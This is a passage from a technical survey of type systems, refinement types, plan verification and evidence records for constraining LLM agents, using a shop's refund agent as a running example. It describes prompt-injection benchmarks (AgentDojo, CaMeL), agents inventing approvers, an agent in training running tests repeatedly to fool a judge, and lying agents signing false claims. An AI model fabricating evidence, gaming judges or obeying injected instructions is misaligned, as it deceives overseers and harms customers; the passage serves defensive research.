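Success(Some(name))     // the code ran and returned a name
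Success(None)           // the code ran and found no approver
Failure(diagnostics)    // no code compiled within the allowed attempts
```

LACUNA also exposes a weakness in the argument that typed absence makes someone decide. When the model writes the code, the model makes the decision. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model receives the task "remind Alice about the team sync". In simplified form, it writes this:

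```
time = first(search_memory("team sync")).or_else("TBD")
email("Alice", "The team sync is " + time)
```

The search returns a list that may be empty, `first` correctly turns it into an option, and `or_else` replaces a missing time with "TBD". The code passes every check because an email body can be any text, but if the search finds nothing, Alice receives an email telling her the meeting is TBD. That could easily happen here, because an earlier step stored the meeting under "team-sync", with a hyphen, and a search for the exact words would miss it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the general limit in their paper: "Well-typed is not correct." In this case, the developer could have prevented the error by giving the reminder function a parameter of type `Time`, since "TBD" is not a time.

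The stricter interface also makes tasks harder for the model. On τ²-bench, a set of 392 simulated customer-service tasks, the model deepseek-v4-flash solved 76 percent through LACUNA and 90 percent through ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, although Zhao and colleagues call the results on par. They don't isolate the cause, but the difficulty of writing Scala that fits the conversation so far probably explains much of the gap, since the compiler rejected 22.4 percent of the model's code on the retail tasks. A developer who uses option types in an ordinary JSON interface avoids this problem.

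### Four ways to write absence in JSON

JSON has no option type, so the developer has to choose how a missing answer will look:

```
{ "amount": 84 }                                              // omitted key
{ "amount": 84, "approved_by": null }                         // null
{ "amount": 84, "approval": "not_in_document" }               // enum member
{ "amount": 84, "approver": { "kind": "not_in_document" } }   // tagged union
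```

An omitted key is different from a null, according to JSON Schema's *null*, a page of the standard's official reference. dottxt, the company behind the Outlines library, recommends omitting a key when nobody asked or the question doesn't apply, and using null when somebody asked and the answer is unknown. A program that treats the two alike can't tell whether a customer has no middle name on file or the form never had a field for one.

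An enum member is one value from a fixed list. It works well where all the answers come from such a list, like the shop's moods. It works badly in a free-text field, because there "not_in_document" is just another text, and `issue_refund` would accept it as the approver's name. A tagged union is a sum type written in JSON. Each alternative is an object with its own fields, and one field, the tag, names the alternative:

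```
"approver": { "anyOf": [
  { "type": "object",
    "properties": { "kind":   { "type": "string", "enum": ["found"] },
                    "value":  { "type": "string" },
                    "source": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["kind", "value", "source"], "additionalProperties": false },
  { "type": "object",
    "properties": { "kind": { "type": "string", "enum": ["not_in_document"] } },
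    "required": ["kind"], "additionalProperties": false }
] }
```

The third alternative, for ambiguous answers, has the same structure, with a list of candidates. The tag should come first so that constrained decoding can block the `value` field once the model has written "not_in_document". If `value` came first, the model would have to write a name before it could report that there was none. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, but Google Cloud's *Structured output* describes an alphabetical order for required fields outside its Python library, which would put "candidates" before "kind" unless the developer sets the order.

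| Encoding | Usual meaning | Can give a reason | Limits in strict modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted key | not asked, or not applicable | no | OpenAI forbids it; Anthropic allows 24 such fields per request |
| null | asked, but unknown | no | Anthropic allows 16 fields with a choice of types per request |
| Enum member | whatever the value's name states | yes | OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values per schema |
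| Tagged union | whatever the tag states | yes, with data | OpenAI requires it to sit inside a field; Anthropic counts it toward the 16 |

When a strict mode requires every key, null has to stand for both "not asked" and "unknown", so a developer who needs the distinction must use a tag such as "not_asked". Under Anthropic's limits, the 369-field financial schema in Ferguson and colleagues' test couldn't make every field nullable in a single strict request. To simplify a schema, Anthropic suggests that if an optional field always has a reasonable default, the developer make it required and have the model write the default. That does little harm for a temperature unit, but for the approver field it would restore the original problem, because the program couldn't tell a default from an answer.

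According to Google Cloud's manual, when a field is required but the prompt lacks the information, the model answers mainly from its training data. The manual recommends nullable fields to reduce invented answers and demonstrates them on a weather forecast with gaps. In the sample output, Tuesday's missing wind speed appears as null because that field is required, while Monday's missing humidity has no key because that field is optional. In both cases the forecast didn't mention the figure, so a program following dottxt's convention would misread Monday's missing key. Python's Pydantic library can also hide the difference between a missing key and a null. According to dottxt's *Optional Fields*, giving a field the default `None` makes it both optional and nullable, and the program sees `None` either way after parsing.

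A small mistake in a schema can remove the unknown option. OpenAI's example of an optional temperature unit lists null among the allowed types, but its enum of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". JSON Schema requires a value to satisfy both, so null is invalid. In *Can't emulate optional properties with Structured Outputs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had adapted the example reported that they could not get a null with any prompt in strict mode, but did get one with strict mode off. Adding null to the enum should fix this.

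### Five steps in a row

An honest option type makes absence visible, and in a chain of steps absences add up. Suppose an agent takes five steps to process a refund, each step returns a value 90 percent of the time, and a missing value stops the run. If the steps are independent, the share of runs that finish is:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
```

About 41 in 100 runs stop early. For 90 percent of runs to finish, each step would have to return a value 98 percent of the time. In practice, missing values tend to occur together, since a badly scanned receipt may lack both the price and the date. If all the missing values fell in the same runs, 90 percent of runs would finish, and if no two fell in the same run, only 50 percent would.

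A developer facing these numbers has four main choices:

| Response to a missing value | Result per 100 runs | Can later steps see that it was missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 59 finish | yes |
| Use a default | 100 finish, 41 of them with at least one default | no, unless the value keeps a tag |
| Ask a person | 100 finish if people always answer, after 50 questions | yes, if human answers have their own case |
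| Retry once | 95 finish if attempts are independent | no |

Stopping when a value is missing is the easiest option to write. In Rust, a question mark after an expression returns a missing value straight to the caller. But the program can stop halfway through. If step four pays the customer and step five can't find an email address, the shop has paid without telling anyone. LACUNA's compiler prevents partial runs only by rejecting code before any of it runs, so it can't prevent one caused by a `None` that appears while accepted code is running. It is safer to do all the lookups before the first action that is hard to undo.

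Replacing an unknown value with a default once again hides that it was missing, though developers are tempted to do it because every run then finishes. This is harmless when the default is correct whatever the missing answer would have been, such as a standard greeting when the customer's name is unknown. Otherwise, the developer can keep a tag on the value, with a case like `Defaulted(value)`, so that a payment function can reject defaulted values even if a greeting function accepts them.

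Asking a person keeps it clear that the value is missing, but answering 50 questions per 100 refunds might take as long as handling many of the refunds by hand. A busy employee may also start approving whatever appears on the screen. The program should at least record the reply as `ByEmployee(name)` rather than as a value the agent found.

The 95 percent figure for retrying assumes that a second attempt has a fresh 90 percent chance of success. That may hold if the first attempt failed because a database was busy. But if the ticket doesn't name an approver, retrying can't find one and only gives the model more chances to invent one. Suppose that for such tickets the model answers `NotInDocument` 80 percent of the time and invents a name 20 percent of the time. If the program makes up to three independent attempts and stops at the first name, it ends up with an invented name 49 percent of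 the time (1 − 0.8³). Retrying is therefore reasonable after a timeout but harmful after `NotInDocument`, and a plain option type represents both as `None`, so the program can't tell which one occurred.

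## The case for attaching checkable conditions to values and actions

An option type makes a program handle a missing answer, but it doesn't restrict an answer that is present, so `Some(8400)` passes as easily as `Some(84)`. The proposals in this group require a program to show that an action's preconditions hold before running the action, regardless of who or what proposed it. A precondition is a statement that must be true before the action starts, such as "the order exists".

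The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't require trusting the model. The same check applies whether the model is strong, weak, or has just read an attacker's instructions in an email. Testing a model in advance gives less assurance because, as Meijer argues in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), evaluations can reveal harmful behavior but can't rule it out. Checking something is also often much easier than producing it. Meijer compares the idea to Java, which verifies compiled code before running it.

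### Implication and counterexamples

A refinement type has the form `{v : T | condition}`, where T is an ordinary type and v stands for the value. In Freeman and Pfenning's 1991 version, programmers could divide a data type into a finite number of subsets, such as the lists with exactly one element. Later systems allowed conditions with arithmetic and logic.

One refinement type is a subtype of another if code can use its values wherever the other type is required. For two refinements of the same basic type, this comes down to logical implication:

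```
{v : Int | P(v)}  is a subtype of  {v : Int | Q(v)}
if, for every integer v, P(v) implies Q(v)
```

The checker hands this question to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula true. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", the theories being those of arithmetic, arrays and so on.) To prove the implication, the checker asks for a counterexample, a value that satisfies P but not Q. If none exists, the implication holds. Suppose some code passes a number between 1 and 250 to a function that accepts at most 200:

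```
0 < v and v <= 250 and not (0 < v and v <= 200)     // has a solution: v = 201
```

The checker rejects the code and can show the programmer the value 201. Solvers can't decide every formula, so practical systems allow only the kinds of conditions that a solver can always decide, such as comparisons and sums of integers.

Early systems of this sort required many annotations. Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala introduced liquid types in 2008 to infer most of them. The programmer supplies a list of simple conditions, such as `0 < v`. The checker starts by assuming all the conditions hold at each point where it needs a type, then drops those the solver can't confirm until the rest are consistent. On a set of programs with array accesses, this cut the annotations needed for a safety proof from 31 percent of the program text to under 1 percent.

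### A refund of at most 200 dollars

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to 200 dollars on any order that exists. Leaving out the approver for now, the payment function has this type:

```
issue_refund(order:  {o : OrderId | exists(o)},
             amount: {v : Int | 0 < v and v <= 200})
```

When the compiler runs, the model hasn't replied yet, so the checker knows only that the amount will be an integer. It rejects a direct call, with 201 as a possible counterexample. The programmer has to add tests:

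```
match find_order(reply.order_id) {                         // run time: a database lookup
  None    => ask_a_person()
  Some(o) => if 0 < reply.amount and reply.amount <= 200   // run time: two comparisons
             then issue_refund(o, reply.amount)            // static: proved for every reply
             else ask_a_manager()
}
```

In the `then` branch, the checker can assume that the comparisons succeeded. The amount must then lie between 1 and 200, which is what the call requires, so the checker finds no counterexample and accepts the call. That proof covers every future reply. When the 84 arrives, the program only has to run the lookup and the comparisons.

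The proof is useful when someone changes the code, though it may seem redundant with the test one line above the payment. Suppose a colleague adds a 15-dollar refund for return postage by writing `issue_refund(o, reply.amount + 15)`. An amount of 190 would still pass the test, but the shop would pay 205. The solver finds such a case, so the new line doesn't compile.

The solver can't query the shop's database, and it treats `exists` as a name without a meaning. The checker accepts the programmer's declaration that any order `find_order` returns satisfies `exists`, so the lookup function becomes part of the trusted base. The proof also doesn't account for changes after the lookup, so someone could cancel the order before the payment. Metere lists this kind of gap among the cases that the agent-skills scheme's guarantee doesn't cover. The limit applies to each call separately, so the agent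 could refund 150 dollars twice. To prevent that, the condition would have to include the amount already refunded, which takes another lookup.

### Ranges, lookups and judgements

A program can decide some conditions from the value alone and others by consulting a record. The rest need somebody's judgement.

| Decided by | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The value alone | the amount is between 1 and 200 | the amount is allowed but incorrect |
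| A lookup | the order exists | the record is wrong or out of date |
| Judgement | the customer is angry | the person or model judging is mistaken |

Suppose the shop wants to send a voucher to angry customers. No formula over the text of a ticket defines anger, so developers often ask a second model:

```
judge_angry  : Ticket -> Bool                            // a language model
send_voucher : {t : Ticket | judge_angry(t)} -> Receipt
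```

The type checker handles this condition just like the limit on the amount. But the condition holds whenever the second model outputs "true", and that output is as unverified as the mood field it was supposed to check. Using a third model to check the second would only add another unverified output.

A judge can still reduce errors. If the first model wrongly reports anger on 12 tickets and the judge rejects three quarters of those reports, three undeserved vouchers go out instead of 12. More than three go out if both models misread the same sarcasm. The shop can measure how often both models make the same mistake, but it can't prove that a particular customer is angry. A type called `JudgedAngry` would therefore describe the value more accurately than one called `Angry`.

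Meijer made a related point in a 2026 conference talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026). Being "safe" isn't a mathematical property of an answer, which Meijer thinks is why so many start-ups use models as judges. Meijer proposes checking actions instead of text. Deleting a file has a definite meaning, so a program can look for it in a plan.

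### Verifying a plan before it runs

An ordinary agent chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. A program that checks the calls one by one may therefore find a problem only after earlier calls have already done damage. *Guardians of the Agents* proposes three stages instead:

1. The model writes a complete plan in JSON, listing the steps, the tool for each step and its arguments. The plan refers to future results by name, such as `emails_fetched`.
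2. A verifier checks the plan against a set of rules. One rule might forbid any path by which the contents of fetched emails could reach an address outside the company.
3. An interpreter runs the plan, but only if it passed.

The model finishes the plan before any tool runs, so instructions hidden in an email can't add a step to it. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can react to a surprise only if the plan has a branch for it. Meijer expects planning in code to help models reason, but acknowledges that nobody has formally measured its effect on how well agents answer requests.

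The article's best example concerns a user who asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model writes a plan with one step, `delete_file("*.txt")`. Suppose the verifier has these postconditions, statements that must be true after the code has run:

```
delete_file(pattern)   ensures: every file that matches the pattern is gone
the user's task        ensures: foo.txt is gone and bar.txt is gone
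```

The plan passes. Both names match the pattern, so both files will be gone, along with every other text file in the folder. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem. A description of what an action changes doesn't settle what it leaves alone. The repair is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same:

```
delete_file(pattern)   ensures: every file that does not match is as it was before
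the user's task        ensures: every file except foo.txt and bar.txt is as it was before
```

Meijer gives only the first of these lines and reports that the "*.txt" plan then fails, but it would still pass, because it removes both files and the task requires nothing more. The second line makes it fail, since the folder might contain a notes.txt that the pattern would delete. The first line is still necessary because without it the verifier couldn't prove that deleting foo.txt leaves notes.txt alone, so it would reject the correct plan too.

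The write-up of the talk includes a stricter design, with code in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. In simplified form:

```
Plan = Done(answer) | ReadFile(path, next) | RemoveFile(path, next)

NoDeletion holds for Done(answer)
NoDeletion holds for ReadFile(path, next)  if it holds for the rest of the plan,

whatever the file contains
```

There is no rule for `RemoveFile`, so nobody can construct a proof of `NoDeletion` for a plan that deletes something. The interpreter accepts only plans that come with a proof. The model can write the proof itself, because a small checker verifies it before anything runs. Meijer credits the idea to 1990s academic work on proof-carrying code. The interpreter must still be trusted, because the proof would be valid even if a bug in the interpreter deleted files while reading them.

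### Conditions on a single call

Metere puts the condition at the point where the program receives a tool call. The call arrives as an "envelope" containing an operation, its arguments and the model's stated reasoning. Each skill comes with a manifest M, which lists the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or sending data over the network. The function that carries out calls has this type:

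```
dispatch : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps} -> Result     // cap(e): the capability e needs
```

If every tool call has to go through `dispatch`, no call outside the manifest can take effect, whatever the model writes. For example, an agent that summarizes documents and has no network capability in its manifest can't use a tool call to send the summary to a stranger. But the condition limits only the kind of action, not its arguments, so a manifest that allows refunds also allows a refund of 8,400 dollars.

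The released version is in JavaScript and throws an error at run time when a call falls outside the manifest. It checks only the calls that reach the dispatcher, so someone has to establish separately that no other code bypasses it. Metere advises developers to keep either the run-time check or the type-level one, because a maintainer may delete a check that looks redundant. That advice is risky for a model's output because, as in the refund code, the static proof starts from a fact that the run-time test supplies.

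*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) proposes a looser design. It draws on design by contract (DbC), in which each software component has stated preconditions and postconditions. Design by contract builds on Tony Hoare's notation {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. When C is a language model, Q holds only some of the time, so the layer estimates the share of runs in which every condition passes.

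When a condition fails, the layer sends the error message back to the model for another attempt, as LACUNA does with compiler errors. This works well if the message contains the information the model lacked, such as "the order's price was 84". If an approver's name is missing, the message can't supply it, and an invented name would satisfy a condition that only requires the field to be filled.

After the last failed attempt, the layer can still return the model's raw output or a default value of the right type. Leoveanu-Condrei sees an advantage in the fact that a failed contract never stops the system. That is reasonable for a summary that a person will read, but a payment function needs to stop when a contract fails. The paper reports no experiments, so it's unclear how often the repairs succeed.

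### Contracts between the steps of a workflow

Some agents follow a workflow, a graph of steps with an English instruction for each. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes preconditions and postconditions for each step based on its instruction. Lean then checks that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps have established. In a refund workflow, a payment step that needs an approver would fail this check if no earlier step looked for one.

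This check depends on an assumption that the paper calls *LLMExec*:

```
if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its postconditions
```

Lean therefore proves that the plan is coherent, but it doesn't prove that the model will carry it out. To test whether coherence helps, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two tasks. For each task, they randomly picked three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other models.

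| Task | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI research papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

Three workflows per group is a small sample, and the passing ones may have been better for unrelated reasons. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed a single workflow. One failing programming workflow didn't carry context from step to step, and fixing that defect raised GPT-5.2's score from 52 to 62 percent and GLM-5's from 48 to 60 percent. But a coherent plan doesn't guarantee success, since the models failed on more than 40 percent of the programming problems with workflows that had passed.

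After a run, the system checks whether each step met its postconditions. Code can decide 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in the tested workflows. A model judges the other 158, such as whether there is enough evidence that a bug fix is complete. The paper also gives a reason to be wary of such judges. When GPT-5.5 scored the programming workflows directly, it gave the three passing ones 2, 0 and 8 points and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8. On average, it gave higher scores to the workflows that worked less well. Its scores for the paper-reading workflows mostly agreed with Lean's results.

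Judges become even less reliable when a model trains against them. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent during training for meeting each step's conditions, but warns that the agent could learn to mislead the judge. For example, if a condition requires repeated attempts at a fix, the agent could run the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper therefore uses code to check for such patterns and penalize them.

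### Who writes the conditions

The main objection to all these designs is that precise specifications rarely exist. Even "delete these two files" needed a frame condition that is easy to forget, and most requests are much vaguer. A customer who writes "please sort this out" hasn't supplied a postcondition, and the shop's idea of a fair refund may exist only in its staff's habits.

Proofs have also taken a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The program itself has about 8,700 lines.

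Supporters can reply that the effort required has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a similar change in translating the 1,276 statements of a textbook on formal proof and verifying each translation. Models completed 97 percent without help. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken 2.5 person-years.

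In both projects, however, the specifications were unusually easy to get. Theorem's software generated the definition of a correct translation automatically. Anthropic's specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The resulting proofs show that, in a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, the test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Avoiding crashes is a requirement that applies to nearly every program, whereas no rule that general determines when a shop owes a customer money.

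Cheaper proofs therefore shift the difficulty to the specification, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue from their work at a verification company, and the specifications that models write are often too weak. But the shop doesn't need a full definition of a fair refund to benefit from conditions. It can rule out the most costly mistakes with a few simple ones:

```
amount + already_refunded(order) <= price_paid(order)
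receiving_account = paying_account(order)
```

A program can check both conditions with lookups and simple arithmetic, and together they limit how much a wrong refund can cost. They don't catch the invented approver, because that requires a condition that checks the field against a record of the approval.

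## The case for letting only recorded evidence create a verified value

A model can satisfy many conditions by guessing. If the approver field must contain an employee's name, "M. Ortiz" passes as long as someone by that name works at the shop. The proposals in this group therefore rely on types like `VerifiedApproval`. Only trusted code can create a value of such a type, and only after finding a record. The model can propose any refund and name any approver, but it can't create the value that the payment function requires.

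As with checkable conditions, nobody has to trust the model. A name invented to fill a required field and a name planted by an attacker both lack a record, so the same check rejects both. The shop can still make a wrong payment, but only if the records or the code around them are faulty, and people can inspect both. The drawback is that somebody has to keep records. If Ortiz approves a refund over the phone, the shop can't pay until someone records the approval.

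### A bibliography the model cannot invent

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, apply the idea to agents that act by writing programs. Their example agent compiles bibliographies, and every entry must come from DBLP, a public database of computer science publications. The agent's programs can use three functions, shown here in simplified form:

```
dblpSearch      : Text         -> BibIO<List<DOI>>      // a DOI identifies one paper
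dblpFetchBib    : DOI          -> BibIO<Trusted<Bib>>   // the only source of Trusted<Bib>
appendToBibFile : Trusted<Bib> -> BibIO<()>             // accepts nothing else
```

`Trusted` is an abstract type, so its constructor is available only inside the library. A program that uses the library can read trusted entries, sort them by year and write the earliest to the file, but it can't build an entry from text or edit one it has fetched.

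Hiding the constructor isn't enough if the program can avoid `appendToBibFile`. In Haskell, the language of the example, the ordinary `writeFile` function could put any text into the bibliography. The `BibIO` type prevents this. A Haskell program's type records how the program can interact with the outside world, and a `BibIO` program can use only the three functions above. Haskell also has a few ways to hide such interaction from the type, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell removes them.

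A developer could get the same protection by offering the model a single tool that both fetches an entry and writes it. But the model would then have to read the entries one by one to find the earliest, instead of sorting them with code.

The system, ELBA, runs the same kind of loop as LACUNA. The model generates a program, and the compiler typechecks it against the required type, here `BibIO<()>`. If there is an error, the message goes back to the model for a retry. ELBA executes the program only once it passes.

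The program may call the model again, for example to look at a search result before choosing what to fetch. This inner call has to fit the type of the program around it, so its limits can be tighter than the outer call's but never looser.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this preserves the type system's guarantees. They treat the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, and replace each call to the model with ordinary code that queries this function, typechecks the reply and runs it. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and the same effects, so anything the language guarantees about all well-typed programs also holds for this one. Because the function is arbitrary, the proof holds even if the model's replies are wrong or adversarial.

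In a test on 100 computer science topics with Claude Sonnet 5, ELBA wrote 925 citations, and none had the wrong authors, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got at least one of these wrong in 19 of its 1,002 citations. The two agents used different sources, so DBLP's quality may explain part of the difference. The test also didn't count accurate but off-topic citations, which the `Trusted` type allows.

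### What the strictness costs

Zhou and colleagues also ran ELBA on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the text agents read. They compared it with CaMeL, an earlier defense against such attacks. These runs used rules about where data may flow, not the `Trusted` type, but they give an idea of the drawbacks of making an agent work under strict policies. The ranges below cover Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4.

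| Tasks completed | ELBA | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on, no attack (of 21) | 8–10 | 4–6 |
| Policies on, under attack (of 105) | 40–52 | 22–30 |
| Policies off, no attack (of 21) | 14–18 | 13–17 |
| Policies off, under attack (of 105) | 78–93 | 55–84 |

ELBA did about twice as well as CaMeL with policies on, though it took three times as long. Every model resisted all the attacks even with policies off, so the attacks couldn't show a difference between the systems. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read an injected instruction received that instruction as its task. In 735 runs per model, ELBA resisted between 425 and 621 attacks without policies. With policies it resisted all 735, but completed 33 to 44 percent fewer of the users' tasks.

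Writing well-typed code accounted for little of this loss. The models needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and they failed to produce a program that compiled in only 7 of 2,688 runs. Most of the loss came from the policies, which also block some legitimate actions.

The hidden constructor has a further gap that matters for the refund. Suppose an agent's program contains these lines:

```
match find_approval("50117") {
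  Some(a) => issue_refund("48213", 84, a)
  None    => ask_a_person("48213")
}
```

If order 50117 has an approval, this code compiles and uses that approval to pay a refund on order 48213. The approval is authentic, but it's for a different order. A bibliography entry doesn't have this problem because it contains everything that has to be right. An approval is useful only together with the order and amount it covers, so its type needs to include both.

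### From a table cell to a claim about the world

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables. In Ren's example, the table lists craters and the question is "Which crater has the largest diameter?" The type of each piece of evidence names the claim it supports. EG-VAR labels an answer "Verified" only if Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, accepts a proof that starts from the result of a tool call.

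1. The question becomes a goal in Lean: find a name and a value for which there is verified evidence that this crater has the largest diameter.
2. The model requests a tool call, which finds the largest number in the diameter column and the name in the same row. Ordinary code runs it.
3. That code returns the result with an attestation, a value recording the query, the source and the answer. The model can use attestations in a proof but can't create them.
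4. The attestation supports two facts about the table. One row holds the largest diameter, 78 kilometers, and the same row has "cleopatra" in its name column.
5. A rule written for this table, called a lift, turns these two facts into a claim about the world, that Cleopatra is the crater with the largest diameter.
6. The model writes a proof that connects these steps, and Lean checks it. If Lean accepts the proof, EG-VAR takes the answer "cleopatra" directly from it. If Lean rejects it, the model sees the error and tries again, up to a limit, after which EG-VAR abstains.

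A single rule creates verified evidence from a tool result:

```
mkVerified : Attested(query, result)
          -> (claim w is one that this result supports)
          -> Evidence Verified w
```

The lift then carries the evidence from the table to the crater:

```
lift : Evidence Verified (row r has the largest diameter, v)
    -> Evidence Verified (row r has n in its "name" column)
    -> Evidence Verified (n is the crater with the largest diameter, v)
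```

This needs writing down, even though it looks obvious, because it assumes that the name column identifies the thing each row is about, and no tool can check that assumption. In the shop's database, a column called `approver` might hold the employee who approved the refund, or the employee whose job it is to decide. Each reading needs a different lift, and only somebody who knows how the shop uses the column can choose between them. Lean takes every lift as an axiom, so a wrong one produces wrong answers with valid proofs. One table of country populations needed 63 lifts, though each can be reused for many questions.

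Evidence in EG-VAR also has one of four grades, which from strongest to weakest are Verified, Supported, Plausible and Speculative. The rules let a proof lower the grade of any evidence but never raise it, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. If the model's judgment that a customer is angry is only Plausible, every conclusion that depends on it is at most Plausible. The shop could allow such a conclusion in a reply template but require a Verified one for `issue_refund`.

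The same rules make EG-VAR abstain without relying on the model to report uncertainty. If a table has no lift for the kind of claim a question needs, no proof exists, and EG-VAR abstains however confident the model is. This sometimes loses a correct answer. In one case Ren describes, EG-VAR abstained because a lift was missing, while a model with the same tools got the right number by chance from a different calculation.

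### Tests on 120 tables

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions about tables from TableBench. An automated pipeline had already written the formal goal for each question, so the test didn't depend on the model's ability to translate English into Lean.

| Setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 of 120 |
| The same tools as EG-VAR, no proofs | 114 of 120 |
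| EG-VAR | 120 of 120 |

The gap between the last two rows comes from six questions. In one, about earthquakes, "which time" could mean a date or a time of day, and the model without proofs chose the reading that is wrong under the benchmark. In most of the others, it combined the wrong numbers, for example by counting 40 people when only 14 met the condition. The prepared goals already specified what each question meant, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of asking a precise question.

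In another test, Ren altered the tables to contradict what models learn in training. One table gave Egypt's population as 12. Sonnet looked up both countries with its tools, received 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, and answered that Egypt has more people. It did this in all three runs, even when the question began with "According to the table below". Overall, Sonnet with tools followed the table on 16 of 20 questions with extreme changes and 18 of 20 with subtle changes. EG-VAR followed it every time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, also followed it every time with tools and no proofs, so EG-VAR's benefit depends on how strongly a model relies on what it learned in training.

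These results show that EG-VAR's answers match its source, but not that they are correct. Egypt has more people than Yemen, and outside an experiment a population of 12 would almost certainly be a typing error. EG-VAR would then label a false answer "Verified", while Sonnet's answer would be true.

In a third test, the model had to write the formal goal itself:

| Outcome, share of 120 questions | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
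|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Verified answer to another defensible reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Disagreement caused by an error in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Formalization error: verified answer to the wrong question | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| No answer | 6.7% | 5.0% |

The formalization errors are the dangerous ones, because Lean accepts the proof and the answer gets the top grade. One question was how many hurricanes occurred in September. The column contained entries such as "September 1979", but the model wrote a goal that counted only entries exactly equal to "September". EG-VAR returned a verified 9 instead of the correct 19. The 1.7 percent for Opus is also less certain than it looks, because Ren ran Opus only on nine questions that Sonnet had failed. The figure assumes that Opus would have made no new mistakes on the other 111.

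These results come from small, tidy problems. Each question involved a single table, and 88 percent needed only one piece of evidence. Ren didn't test sources that disagree, data that changes over time, or free text such as a support ticket. Ren's description of the lifts as "audited" also warrants some caution. One language model drafted them, another reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but didn't correct individual entries. A shop that used such lifts to pay refunds would want an employee to read them.

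### Claims that pass between agents

EG-VAR keeps the evidence and the answer in one system, but when one agent asks another to act, the receiving agent usually gets only a message. In the main example in *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81, and adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order and that the refund tests passed. A digital signature would prove who sent the message, but the sender might be wrong, and Ghosh points out that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie".

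Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, attaches records to each claim. The sending agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which keeps a log that can only grow. The agent cannot access the log or the signing keys. Each message includes the relevant log entries and a short cryptographic proof that they belong to the log. The receiver can check the entries and proof in about a millisecond, without contacting anyone.

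The log distinguishes two kinds of tool result. If the agent ran a tool and reported the outcome, the record is only the agent's word. If a separate executor ran the tool and reported to the signer directly, the record counts as evidence. The signer marks which kind it is based on who sent the report, so an agent can't promote its own report by adding a field. Each claim then gets one of three results:

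| Result | When the receiver assigns it | Example for "the tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| proven | a record from someone other than the agent shows what the claim states | the executor ran the tests and recorded success |
| unproven | there is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or a record that might not match | the agent ran the tests and reported success |
| failed | the claim is malformed, or its evidence is invalid, contradicts it or doesn't support it | the executor recorded that the tests failed |

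An option type would have to combine the last two rows into `None`. Keeping them separate lets the receiver treat a claim without evidence as the sender's unproven statement, and reject a message if a claim's evidence has been altered. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the receiver flagged all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

The difficult part is deciding which records support which claim. Agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then truthfully state that Alice approved "refund-81-approved". The protocol therefore requires three linked records:

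```
decision   the call that the agent wanted to make, with its tool
request    the signer's question to Alice about that call
approval   Alice's answer
```

An early version also left the receiver to compare the approval with the request, so a $5 approval could support a $50 refund. The current version can check that the approval covers the refund in the message, either by comparing the tool and its arguments or by checking the limits Alice set. This check addresses the problem of the mismatched approval for order 50117.

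### 712 false claims

To test the protocol, Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages from real runs, in which tests ran, programs wrote files and people answered approval requests. Of these, 712 contained lies, such as invented events, altered records and expired permissions. The receiver rejected 626 of the 712, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted 10.

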